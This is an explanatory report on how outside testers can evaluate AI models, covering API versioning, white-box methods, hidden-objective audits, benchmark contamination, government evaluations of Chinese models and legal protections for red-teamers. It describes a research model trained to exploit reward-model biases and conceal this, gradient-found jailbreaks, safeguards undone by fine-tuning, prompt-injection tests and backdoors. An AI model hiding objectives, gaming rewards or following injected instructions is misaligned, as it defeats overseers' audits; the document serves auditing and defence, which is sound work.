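The developer itself may present a version that differs from the published one. In April 2025, Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick and announced a high score on LMArena, a leaderboard where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Willison first wrote in *Initial impressions of Llama 4* that Maverick was in second place, then added that the leaderboard model was not the one Meta had released. Meta's announcement had attributed the score to an "experimental chat version".

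LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the experimental version wrote longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025), and it changed its policies. In Meta's defence, the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions, and Meta had labelled the entry as experimental, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. But readers had no indication that the score did not apply to the model they could download.

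The released version came 32nd when LMArena added it to its leaderboard, according to a social media post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. The original ranking was therefore a poor guide to how much people would like the published weights. The drop doesn't mean that the released model fails at more tasks, because the leaderboard measures which answers people prefer. LMArena could compare the two versions because Meta had published the weights. If Meta had released only the code, outsiders would have had no second model to put on the leaderboard.

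### What would close the gap

Providers could solve much of the versioning problem by giving each version a name that always refers to the same weights and settings, and keeping old versions available long enough for others to repeat a test. Michaelov and colleagues add that users need some assurance that the provider does both, and they knew of no closed provider that offered fixed names, continued access and this assurance. Testers can help by recording the version, the date and the exact address they used. Zhang and colleagues also recommend repeating a few identification questions every day or every few thousand requests.

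Tracing a limitation to one part of the hosted system requires different information. If a provider disclosed its quantization, sampling settings, hidden instructions and filters, a tester with the weights could reproduce the system and switch off one part at a time. A provider that keeps the weights private could instead offer the model through its API without hidden instructions or filters, as OpenAI once did with GPT-3. The tester in the Wolof example could then see whether the refusals disappeared.

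Users still have to trust the provider's disclosure, but attested serving would reduce how much trust they need. The provider runs the model in a trusted execution environment, an area of a processor that protects the software inside it from tampering. The hardware issues a signed statement of what it has loaded, including a hash of the weights (a short code calculated from the whole file). A user can compare this hash with that of the published file. Changing even one weight would almost certainly change the hash.

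Cai and colleagues measured how much this protection slows Llama 3 8B. With 64 simultaneous requests, the first token arrived 16% later, but total output fell by less than 3%. Proving mathematically that an answer came from a particular model is much slower. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues cite a method that takes several minutes to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion weights.

Attestation would be especially useful for a developer that publishes its code but keeps its weights private. The developer could publish a hash of the weights without revealing them, and outsiders could confirm that the API was running the published code with the same weights as before. They would have to trust the chip's maker, and the attestation would not cover filters that run elsewhere. Few of the services described here would adopt it without pressure, since it requires special hardware and they could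 no longer make changes unnoticed.

If the weights are public, testers can avoid most of these problems by running the model themselves. They know which version they have, and no provider can add instructions or filters to it. Michaelov and colleagues still advise them to keep a copy of the weights and record their hardware and software. The results describe only the published model, so a hospital that plans to use a company's hosted version through an API should test that API as well.

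## What do weights and training data add?

A tester who has the weights can repeat the API tests on a copy that nobody else can change. They can also calculate how likely the model is to give any particular answer, search systematically for failures, examine what happens inside the model and train it further. Training data help testers find out where the model's abilities came from and whether it was trained on the test.

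Casper and colleagues list which tests each level of access permits. The table below adapts their list for a tester who has public code and an API that returns only text.

| Method | Possible with code and API? | Possible with weights? | Needs training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test questions and hand-written attacks | Yes | Yes | No |
| Comparing the probabilities of chosen answers | No | Yes | No |
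| Searching for failures with gradients | Only by borrowing another model's weights | Yes | No |
| Examining internal activations | No | Yes | No |
| Fine-tuning | Only if the API offers it | Yes | No |
| Looking for test questions in the training data | No | No | Yes |

### What a tester can do with the weights

The simplest benefit of having the weights is that a tester can rerun a test exactly. The tester fixes the weights, the prompt, the sampling settings and the seed, the number from which a computer derives its "random" choices. On the same hardware and software, the model should then usually give the same answer, so a second person can study the same failure that the first one reported.

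The weights also give the probabilities that most APIs withhold. Michaelov and colleagues think the most reliable way to test a model's grammar is to compare these probabilities. For example, if a model gives "The keys to the cabinet is lost" a higher probability than the same sentence with "are", it is biased towards the agreement error, even if it would probably never write either sentence.

Gradients let a tester search for failures instead of guessing where they are. A gradient is a list of numbers showing how much a small change in each part of the input would change the output. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. With the weights, one pass forwards through the network and one backwards gives the effect of every one of them on the model's error, L. The tester then nudges each number slightly in the direction that makes the error larger:

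x′ = x + ε × sign(∂L/∂x)

where ε is the size of the nudge. The image looks the same to a person, but 150,528 tiny changes all push the model towards a mistake. With an API that returned scores, the simplest way to estimate the same gradient would be to change one number at a time, which takes 150,529 queries for a single step. Cleverer methods need fewer, but Casper and colleagues describe many black-box attacks as inefficient versions of what the weights provide directly.

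This is harder with language models, because a word can't be changed by a small amount. Testers instead use gradients to shortlist replacement words, then try them and keep the best. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish, and a person writing ordinary sentences would almost certainly never find them. Users wouldn't type them by accident, so these failures matter more for security than for everyday reliability. A tester can also find such a prompt on an open-weight model and try it on a closed one. According to Casper and colleagues, several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were found this way.

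Activations are the numbers that a network calculates on the way from input to output. A common way to read them is a probe, a small classifier that predicts something about the input from the activations alone:

P = σ(w·h + b)

where h is the list of activations, w and b are numbers that the tester fits to examples, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who worries that a model panders to its users' politics. With an API, the auditor can only collect answers and look for signs of pandering. With the weights, the auditor can train a probe to tell whether the user has claimed to be conservative or liberal. If the probe can do no better than guess, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers to the user's politics.

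A large language model very likely does represent something as obvious as a user's stated politics. The probe would then succeed, but the auditor still wouldn't know whether the model uses that information. A failed probe is also ambiguous, because the information may be there in a form that a simple classifier misses.

Fine-tuning is the most useful of these methods for telling whether an apparent inability is real. Suppose a model fails 200 translations into Wolof, however the tester words the request. The tester trains it further on 100 other translations and then tries the 200 again. If it now gets most of them right, it must have known a good deal of Wolof already, because 100 examples are far too few to teach a language. If it still fails, that is stronger evidence of an inability than prompting alone could provide, although more examples or better training settings might have worked.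 In both cases, the original failure still affects customers who can only use the API.

Fine-tuning can also help show whether a model is unable to do something or has been trained to refuse. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which training on a few harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety measures. Those measures had kept the models from using harmful knowledge but had not removed it.

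Public source code becomes more valuable when an auditor can fine-tune the model. Developers often spend weeks working out the settings for fine-tuning, and an auditor who has their code doesn't have to repeat that work.

### Is black-box access enough?

These methods are the main basis for Casper and colleagues' claim that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit. The paper argues that there are so many possible inputs that testers have to guess which ones are relevant, and they miss unusual failures. Testers using an API also can't tell the model's behavior from the effects of its filters. A developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Asking the model to explain a decision doesn't help much, because its explanation often doesn't match how it reached the answer. Even when black-box testers find a fault,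 they can suggest little beyond training the model on the failed examples, which may not remove the cause. The paper adds that a weak audit can be worse than none if it leads the public to trust a system that nobody has examined properly.

People can find many limitations without weights or training data, just by asking a model questions. Deußer and colleagues used only an API to show that Jev reads Nigerian Fulfulde badly, and Artificial Analysis also uses questions to measure how often dozens of models guess. Casper and colleagues partly agree. Their evidence for gradient-based attacks is strongest for image models, and they concede that some black-box methods are competitive for language models, where prompts written by people are among the most effective attacks.

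Their argument about the number of inputs is also weaker than it seems, because someone with the weights can't try every input either. An evaluator could avoid the problem by understanding the model's mechanism well enough to predict its behaviour on whole classes of inputs. The weights are necessary for this but not sufficient, and researchers have managed it mainly for simple tasks.

The case for access to weights is strongest when a fault is rare, when someone needs to know its cause, or when a developer claims the model doesn't have it.

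In 2021, while lobbying over the EU's draft AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. They compare black-box testing to judging software without reading or modifying its source code. Google was close to right if "source code" means only the programs, but its claim is much weaker if the term also covers the weights.

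Developers could allow most of these tests without publishing anything. One proposal is an API that lets auditors run white-box methods on the developer's servers without being able to copy the weights. Another is to host auditors on site, as nuclear facilities do for the more than 300 inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency. A third is to give auditors complete access to a mock version of the model, where they can write tests that the developer then runs on the real one. If the code is already public, outsiders could build the mock model themselves and would need the developer only for the final run.

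### Four teams and a hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic that compared different kinds of access. The researchers gave a model a bad objective and asked teams of auditors to find it. They first trained the model on invented documents about 52 supposed biases in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these biases. It also exploited others that the training had never rewarded, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models. The researchers also trained it not to admit to this.

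Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which had only an API, did not. The successful teams' methods included prompts designed to make the model reveal its objective, searches of the training data, and sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into features that people can often interpret.

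Four teams are a very small sample. If one team was bound to fail and access made no difference, there was a one in four chance that it would be the API team. The design also doesn't separate the effect of the weights from that of the training data, since three teams had both and the API team had neither. The data may well have helped more, because they included documents describing the biases that the model exploited, whereas they wouldn't describe an ordinary flaw such as poor Wolof.

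*AuditBench* (2026), a larger experiment by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, had different results. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it would not disclose when asked. An AI agent investigated the models with different sets of tools. White-box tools sometimes helped, but the agent did best with black-box tools that used other models to write varied prompts. Some tools that worked well on their own did not improve the agent's results.

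The two experiments don't contradict each other, because a skilled person might make good use of an interpretability tool even if an agent can't. But the later experiment has far more cases, and its results make it hard to cite the 2025 game as proof that auditors need the weights to find a hidden behaviour.

### When the test is in the training data

Train-test overlap arises because developers train language models on much of the public internet, which includes many of the tests that people use to evaluate them. Let o be the share of test questions that the model saw in training, m its accuracy on those questions and a its accuracy on new ones. Then

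score = (1 − o)a + om

Suppose 200 of a test's 1,000 questions were in a model's training data. If the model gets 95% of those questions right but only 60% of the new ones, it will answer 190 + 480 = 670 correctly and score 67%. A second model trained on none of the questions and scoring 64% would look worse, although it is more accurate on new questions.

Someone with the training data can correct for this by searching it for long runs of words that also appear in the test, then scoring the model only on the questions without a match. In this example, that brings the first model back to 60%. The search can miss questions that someone has reworded or translated, so it gives a lower limit on the overlap. Without the data, a tester has only indirect evidence. Using the weights, they might find that the model assigns a suspiciously high probability to a question's exact wording, but the probability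 can also be high because the sentence is of a common kind.

*Language Model Developers Should Report Train-Test Overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) found that nine of 30 developers had made the overlap between their models' training data and test data known or measurable. Four had released their training data under open licences, so anyone could check, and five had published their own statistics and methods. Three more supplied information after the researchers contacted them. There was little sign of improvement by December 2025, when none of the 13 companies in the Foundation Model Transparency Index disclosed the overlap. However, the two samples differ, and the index left out several research groups that publish everything. Michaelov and colleagues name Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM as model families with open data, training code and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved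 at intervals during training.

Developers can release a model's weights without releasing its training data. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes DeepSeek as saying that its web data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, though it had not included them on purpose during the final part of pretraining. The report's scorers noted that DeepSeek did not make clear which data it had collected itself and which came from existing datasets. A tester can download DeepSeek's weights but has no way to search the training data for test questions.

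Another approach is to use questions that the model can't have seen. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Max Fenkell of Scale AI argues that governments need their own unpublished tests because models "overfit" to widely distributed ones. Testing through an API makes it harder to keep questions secret. Michaelov and colleagues point out that a developer may train on what its users type, including test questions, so using a test can contaminate it. Running the weights locally avoids this because the questions stay on the tester's machines.

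Training data are useful for more than detecting overlap. If a model is bad at Wolof, a tester can measure how much Wolof its training data contained. Casper and colleagues describe audits of widely used datasets that found hateful content and child-abuse material earlier users had overlooked. They add that an auditor who learns that the people who rated a model's answers in training were an unrepresentative group will know which biases to look for. To show that a particular part of the data caused a behaviour, researchers may also need checkpoints saved during training, or several training runs from different random starting points.

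### Testing DeepSeek without its help

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has evaluated several Chinese open-weight models. Its evaluations are a good example of what outsiders can do with downloadable weights and no cooperation from the developer.

The first large study by NIST's CAISI, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, appeared in September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some of them private. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cybersecurity tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When CAISI hid malicious instructions in the models' working material, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow them as agents built on the leading American models. When CAISI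 used a common method of bypassing safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reported that CAISI ran the weights itself. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models did. Since CAISI was not using DeepSeek's own service, the cause had to be in the model rather than in a filter on the company's website.

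In April 2026, CAISI tested a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's own results suggested it was about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, both then about two months old. CAISI (2026) judged it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old.

| Test | Questions public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 97% | 92% | 100% |
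| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Yes | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | Yes | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Yes | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | No | 46% | 63% | 79% |

It is reasonable to suspect that DeepSeek trained on the public tests, but only the training data could confirm it. The model was close to Opus 4.6 on the first three tests and far behind on both private ones. However, it was also far behind on the hacking test, which is public (CAISI estimated that score from part of the test). The tests also measure different skills, and the mathematics and science questions are now so easy for leading models that there is little room for a gap.

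CAISI combined the scores with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as an exam question with a difficulty δ, and assumes that the probability of success is

p = σ(θ − δ)

Here θ is a single number for a model's ability, not its weights. CAISI then converted the abilities to a scale on which 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, the formula gives Opus 4.6 a 76% chance of success and GPT-5.5 a 93% chance. A single number is convenient for ranking models but hides how their abilities vary by subject. The table shows that DeepSeek V4 Pro beats Opus 4.6 at mathematics and loses badly at puzzles, so the separate scores are a better guide to its limitations.

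CAISI took the same approach with GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and describes the set-up in detail in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The team downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers. It used a quantized version because Z.ai appears to serve that version to its customers. To check the set-up for mistakes, it first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores. It also used a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics, and the scores would have been 5 to 10% lower without it.

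Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% on PortBench (standard error 4.5 points), and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7% (standard error 4.0 points). The gap is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. However, PortBench tests only one kind of programming. CAISI also keeps the questions private, so Z.ai and everyone else have to trust that they are fair.

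The comparison with American models did depend on their developers. For its capability tests, CAISI used versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the outer safeguards switched off, which the public can't get. It needed no special access from Z.ai to test GLM-5.2. In the safeguard tests, the American models had their filters on and GLM-5.2 had none, as it would if a customer hosted it. Those tests fairly reflect what each customer gets, but they don't compare the models alone. CAISI also warned that tests of Z.ai's own API might give different results.

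A test of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, shows how a lack of weights can limit an evaluation. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published their results on 23 July 2026, four days before developer Moonshot AI's deadline for releasing the weights. The evaluators ran only a selection of tests because of how the model was hosted, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They estimated the model's overall cyber ability from one benchmark of 41 tasks, so the estimate is less certain than those for other models.

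On those 41 tasks, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the strongest models achieved it on an average of 20. But Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, though it reached only step 17 on average.

GLM-5.2 scored 24% on the 41 tasks in the same assessment, while CAISI had reported 21.4% two weeks earlier. The weights had not changed, so the difference probably comes from chance or a change in the test software.

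Critics have questioned CAISI's independence. In the 2025 press release, the Secretary of Commerce, whose department includes CAISI, said that American AI "dominates". The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda. It also notes that CAISI's chart shows a widening gap between the United States and China, while an index from Artificial Analysis shows a fairly steady one. CAISI called the 2025 results preliminary and acknowledged limits in its methods, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*.

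CAISI chose its benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 Pro before it saw the results, so it could not have picked the ones that made the model look worst. Other evaluators can also test the same weights. UK AISI and CAISI both found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on narrow cybersecurity tasks, which is good evidence that CAISI's measurements are sound. UK AISI put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the best closed models, a smaller gap than the six to ten months it had measured for earlier open-weight models. The two institutes disagree mostly about how the gap is changing, which depends on the choice of tests and models.

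### What full access leaves unproved

Casper and colleagues call white-box and thorough outside-the-box access "necessary but not sufficient" for a rigorous audit. One reason is that nobody can yet read a large model's weights as a programmer reads code. Probes and sparse autoencoders identify some of what a model represents, but a tester who finds no sign of a flaw can't tell whether the flaw is absent or the tool missed it. Michaelov and colleagues add that an open model doesn't guarantee well-chosen test questions. For example, CAISI found that the censorship in Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, differed between languages, which an English-only test would have missed.

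The hardest case is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger, such as an odd phrase. After the 2025 study, some people claimed online that DeepSeek's weights were compromised. Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, replied that the study contained no evidence of backdoors or malicious code. He is right that poor scores and weak safeguards are not signs of a backdoor. But he goes too far in writing that DeepSeek had enabled anyone to recreate its models from scratch, because the training data are not public.

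CAISI has since been renamed CAISSI, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists assessing foreign systems for possible backdoors among its duties. In November 2026, a joint report from the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) concluded that the behaviour and security of Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect.

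Testers can't rule out a backdoor by trying every possible trigger, whoever built the model. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10²⁵ possible triggers of just five tokens, and trying them all at a million tests a second would take about 300 billion years. A tester with the weights can use gradients to look for likely triggers, or check the activations for anything unusual. This greatly narrows the search, but finding nothing doesn't prove that the model has no backdoor.

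## What stops outsiders from testing a model they can reach?

In the first transparency index, no developer with a public API lost the point for outside evaluation of limitations because of a restrictive usage policy. Five months later, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) wrote in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that leading companies' terms of service prohibited independent evaluation of most sensitive flaws. Several people worked on both papers.

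The two findings are compatible because they concern different tests. Usage policies don't normally stop anyone from asking a chatbot to translate a recipe into Wolof and counting the mistakes. But a tester who wants to know whether the model's safeguards work in Wolof has to ask it for harmful material in that language, which usage policies normally forbid. Such tests matter because earlier research, cited by Longpre and colleagues, found vulnerabilities in less common languages.

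### Terms of service and suspended accounts

A usage policy lists what people may not do with a model. The terms of service make the policy part of a contract, so a company can sue anyone who breaks it or close their account. Longpre and colleagues found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney ruled out much of the published research on safeguards, including work on jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards.

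Companies enforced these terms unevenly. OpenAI was often lax, but Longpre and colleagues knew of cases where OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research. Longpre and colleagues withheld most details to protect the researchers, so readers can't judge how common or how justified the suspensions were.

The one case in the paper is that of Reid Southen, an artist and co-author who had documented a "visual plagiarism problem" in Midjourney's image generator. Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. Suspensions without refunds can soon cost a tester hundreds of dollars, and opening a new account is difficult when the company has also blocked the tester's credit card and email address. In its terms at the time, Midjourney warned that if users knowingly infringed copyright and this cost the company money, "we're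 going to come find You and collect that money from You".

A suspension also stops the harmless tests a researcher runs from the same account. Longpre and colleagues report that some researchers therefore chose milder topics or shared sensitive findings only with friends. This evidence comes from informal conversations among people who wanted better access, but it leaves out anyone too worried to start testing, so the effect could be larger than reported. The research Longpre and colleagues knew of was concentrated on OpenAI's models and Meta's Llama 2. People could test Llama 2 on their own computers without risking an account suspension.

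### Restrictions on publishing and on open weights

A contract can also allow a test but forbid the tester from publishing the results. Some database vendors have used such clauses for decades. A customer can still use the results to choose a product, but nobody else can check them or use them to compare products.

The terms of at least three major AI providers seem more permissive. Before releasing the logs of an experiment in which models played a text adventure, Bronder (2026), in *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation*, reviewed the terms of Anthropic, OpenAI and Z.ai as they stood on 15 July 2026. All three left ownership of the outputs with the user, and none barred publishing them as research data, so evaluators can in effect publish a model's score by publishing all its answers.

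This was a side note in a paper on another subject, and Bronder says it is not legal advice. It also doesn't settle which questions a tester may ask. Trying to get instructions for a weapon would break a usage policy, but playing a text adventure is unlikely to.

Bronder did find one restriction that affects testers. Z.ai's API terms restrict using its models' outputs to train or label other models. A researcher who wanted to train a small classifier to recognise GLM-5.2's typical mistakes might therefore need Z.ai's permission to use answers from the API. Running the published weights would probably avoid the API terms.

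Open weights can also come with restrictions. Longpre and colleagues note that Llama 2's licence would end a user's access if the model's outputs became part of a lawsuit over intellectual property. This could deter a publisher from testing whether the model reproduces its books, since the publisher would want to use the results in court. Meta also reserved the right to decide whether a tester had acted in good faith and to withdraw permission to use the model. Meta could not delete the tester's copy, but a university's lawyers would probably tell the laboratory to stop using it.

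People in regions that a developer blocks can't run any API tests. This most affects tests of languages and local knowledge, because the people best able to judge the answers may live where the service isn't offered. Some researchers use unofficial resellers instead, but these may not serve the model they advertise. Longpre and colleagues add that companies may vary their policies by region, so test results from one country may not apply in another.

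### What a test costs

API providers usually charge by the token, with separate prices for input and output. For n answers, the cost is

cost = n × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

Suppose a tester asks a leading model 3,000 questions ten times each. Each question is 1,000 tokens long, and the model writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning and answer in response. At an assumed $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, each answer costs 13 cents and the whole test costs $3,900, which a research group could afford but many individuals could not. Testing agents, which work through long tasks in many steps, costs more. If each attempt uses two million input tokens and 50,000 output tokens, 100 tasks with five attempts each would cost about $5,600 at the same prices.

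A tester who hosts an open-weight model pays no fee per answer, but a very large model needs a lot of hardware. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. Storing it takes 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and running it takes some more memory. Servers often hold eight such chips, so the tester would rent two servers. At an assumed $2 per chip per hour, the 16 chips would cost $32 an hour.

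If these servers write 2,000 tokens a second in total, the 150 million output tokens in this test take about 21 hours and cost $667. Two days of setting up and fixing errors would bring the total to about $2,200. The tester pays for those two days even if the test is small:

| Answers | API | Rented servers, with two days of setup |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | $39 | $1,543 |
| 3,000 | $390 | $1,603 |
| 30,000 | $3,900 | $2,203 |
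| 300,000 | $39,000 | $8,203 |

With these assumptions, renting becomes cheaper at about 14,000 answers. This figure depends heavily on prices and server speed. Hosting companies also sell access to open-weight models by the token, which saves the setup, but the tester must trust the company to run the right weights.

Rate limits, which cap how many requests an account can send in a given time, also hinder large tests. At 50 requests a minute, 30,000 answers take ten hours and three million take about six weeks, and the provider may well change the model in that time. A low limit therefore does little to stop a tester from finding a common weakness, but it can prevent a search for failures that happen once in a million uses.

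Some developers give researchers free credits, as the transparency index also records. Longpre and colleagues welcomed these programmes but reported that some applicants never received an answer. They also reported a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped. A developer that chooses who gets free access can leave out its critics, even if its terms treat everyone alike.

### The safe harbor proposal

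Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers make two promises to people who test their models in good faith. The first is a legal safe harbor, a promise not to sue. In the United States, a developer might otherwise sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, or a section of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act on getting around technical protections. OpenAI has already argued, when the New York Times sued it over copyright, that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

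In return, testers would have to follow published rules requiring them to avoid harming users, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The developer alone could not decide whether a tester had acted in good faith. The promise would not protect anyone from criminal charges, so a tester who generated illegal images could still be prosecuted.

Under the second promise, a technical safe harbor, developers would try not to suspend testers' accounts. A developer could let universities or non-profits approve researchers and give them access through the institution's API key. Alternatively, researchers could register their plans in advance. If the developer's software then flagged an account, staff would check whether the behaviour matched the plan, and the researcher could appeal to an independent reviewer.

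The paper lists the protection that seven companies offered in early 2024:

| Company | Protection for testers | Appeal against enforcement? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research, and some research on model safety | Yes |
| Anthropic | Security research, with good faith at its sole discretion | None found |
| Meta | Security research, with good faith at its sole discretion | None found |
| Cohere | No safe harbor, but allowed stress tests if testers reported violations | None found |
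| Google | None | None found |
| Inflection | None | Yes |
| Midjourney | None | Yes |

One objection to protecting researchers is that criminals could pose as them. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on what a person did, which a court could examine afterwards. Someone who used a model to plan a fraud would have broken the rules and could not claim protection. Criminals also have less reason than researchers to worry about losing an account, so strict enforcement may mainly discourage the people who would report a flaw.

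This is a good reply about lawsuits but a weaker one about suspensions, because a later investigation can't take back dangerous instructions a model has already given. Advance registration deals with much of this problem, since an account without a registered plan would get no exemption.

Developers might also object to the work of reviewing thousands of researchers. The proposal would pass much of that work to universities, which would be responsible for misuse of their keys. Meta had already given researchers access to social media data through the University of Michigan. But a system based on institutions favours people who belong to one. In the sketch of the registration process, applicants state whether their account is affiliated with a recognised research institution, and an independent artist such as Southen might not qualify. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the proposal needs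 to engage more with counterarguments and provide more evidence about the trade-offs.

OpenAI acted first, adding "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" to its safe harbor after seeing an early draft, though the scope remained somewhat unclear. IBM has disclosed a policy on good-faith testing, which earned it a point in the 2025 transparency index, but the point doesn't show how much protection the policy gives. The companies that signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice have also promised not to retaliate against certain evaluators.

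### Where a finding goes

Suppose a tester discovers that a model often confuses "once a day" with "once an hour" when it translates medicine labels into Wolof. If the tester only writes a paper, the developer's engineers may never read it. A company that has built a pharmacy app on the model won't know to warn its users. Other models trained on similar data may make the same mistake, but nobody will have told their developers to check.

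Software companies have long had procedures for reporting security holes, and some pay rewards called bug bounties. Longpre and colleagues found that the equivalent programmes at AI companies mostly covered traditional security problems, such as someone getting into another person's account. Researchers who found other flaws had no clear norms on whether to warn the company before publishing or whether to release the prompts that caused a failure. Their chance of getting a reply varied widely between companies.

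*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and others, proposes three remedies. Testers would file standard flaw reports under agreed rules, so that a developer could reproduce each problem and decide how urgent it is. Developers would accept reports on a much broader range of flaws and protect the people who send them. A shared system would pass each report to everyone the flaw affects, including other developers and the companies that build on their models.

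In the Wolof example, a useful report would give the model version, the exact prompts, the settings and the share of labels that were wrong. The pharmacy company could then immediately have a person check each translation, even if the developer took months to improve the model. The report would also make it harder for the developer to say later that it didn't know about the errors, though it couldn't force the developer to fix them.

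In 2026, the European Commission launched a complaints tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build on other firms' models, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. All three are for reporting suspected breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. A mistranslated label may be dangerous without being a breach by the model's developer, so a tester could have a serious finding and no official place to report it.

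### What the EU's code gives outside evaluators

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way for developers to comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary. Its safety chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. The experts who led the drafting assumed the chapter would cover about 5 to 15 companies, and warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

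There had been talk of dropping outside evaluation from the code, but the final version kept it as a requirement, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The text, available on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, gives evaluators different rights before and after a model's release:

| | Before release | After release |
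|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Qualified independent experts, in addition to the developer's own tests | An "adequate number" of independent evaluators, under published selection criteria |
| Access to the model | Where appropriate, activations, gradients, word probabilities and the version with the fewest safeguards | Free access to the most capable version on the market, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards |
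| Information | Where appropriate, hidden instructions, relevant training data, test sets and earlier results | No specific list |
| Time | At least 20 business days for most tests | No specific period |

These are much better conditions than an ordinary API customer gets. Evaluators can measure what the safeguards do by comparing the model with the version that has fewer of them.

After release, developers also promise not to train on evaluators' test runs without permission, and not to punish evaluators, legally or technically, for testing or publishing. Evaluators must not disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings as threats. They must also follow the developer's disclosure procedure, but the developer can't delay publication more than 30 business days after learning of a finding, except in rare cases such as when publication would materially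 increase the risk.

This is close to the safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues wanted, but for fewer people. The developer selects the evaluators, and the promise appears to cover only them. Someone who finds a flaw through the public API without an invitation still depends on the company's ordinary terms. The developer doesn't need outside evaluators if the model is no riskier than an earlier one that it has shown to be safe. It can also release a model without outside evaluation if it has searched properly and found nobody qualified. The code doesn't define "adequate" access, so developers and evaluators may disagree about what it requires.

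The code's subject is also narrower than a model's limitations. Under the code, developers must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. The code also lists hallucination and a "lack of performance reliability" among possible sources of systemic risk, so an evaluator might study them in that context. But a developer could follow the whole chapter without letting anyone test how well its model translates medicine labels.

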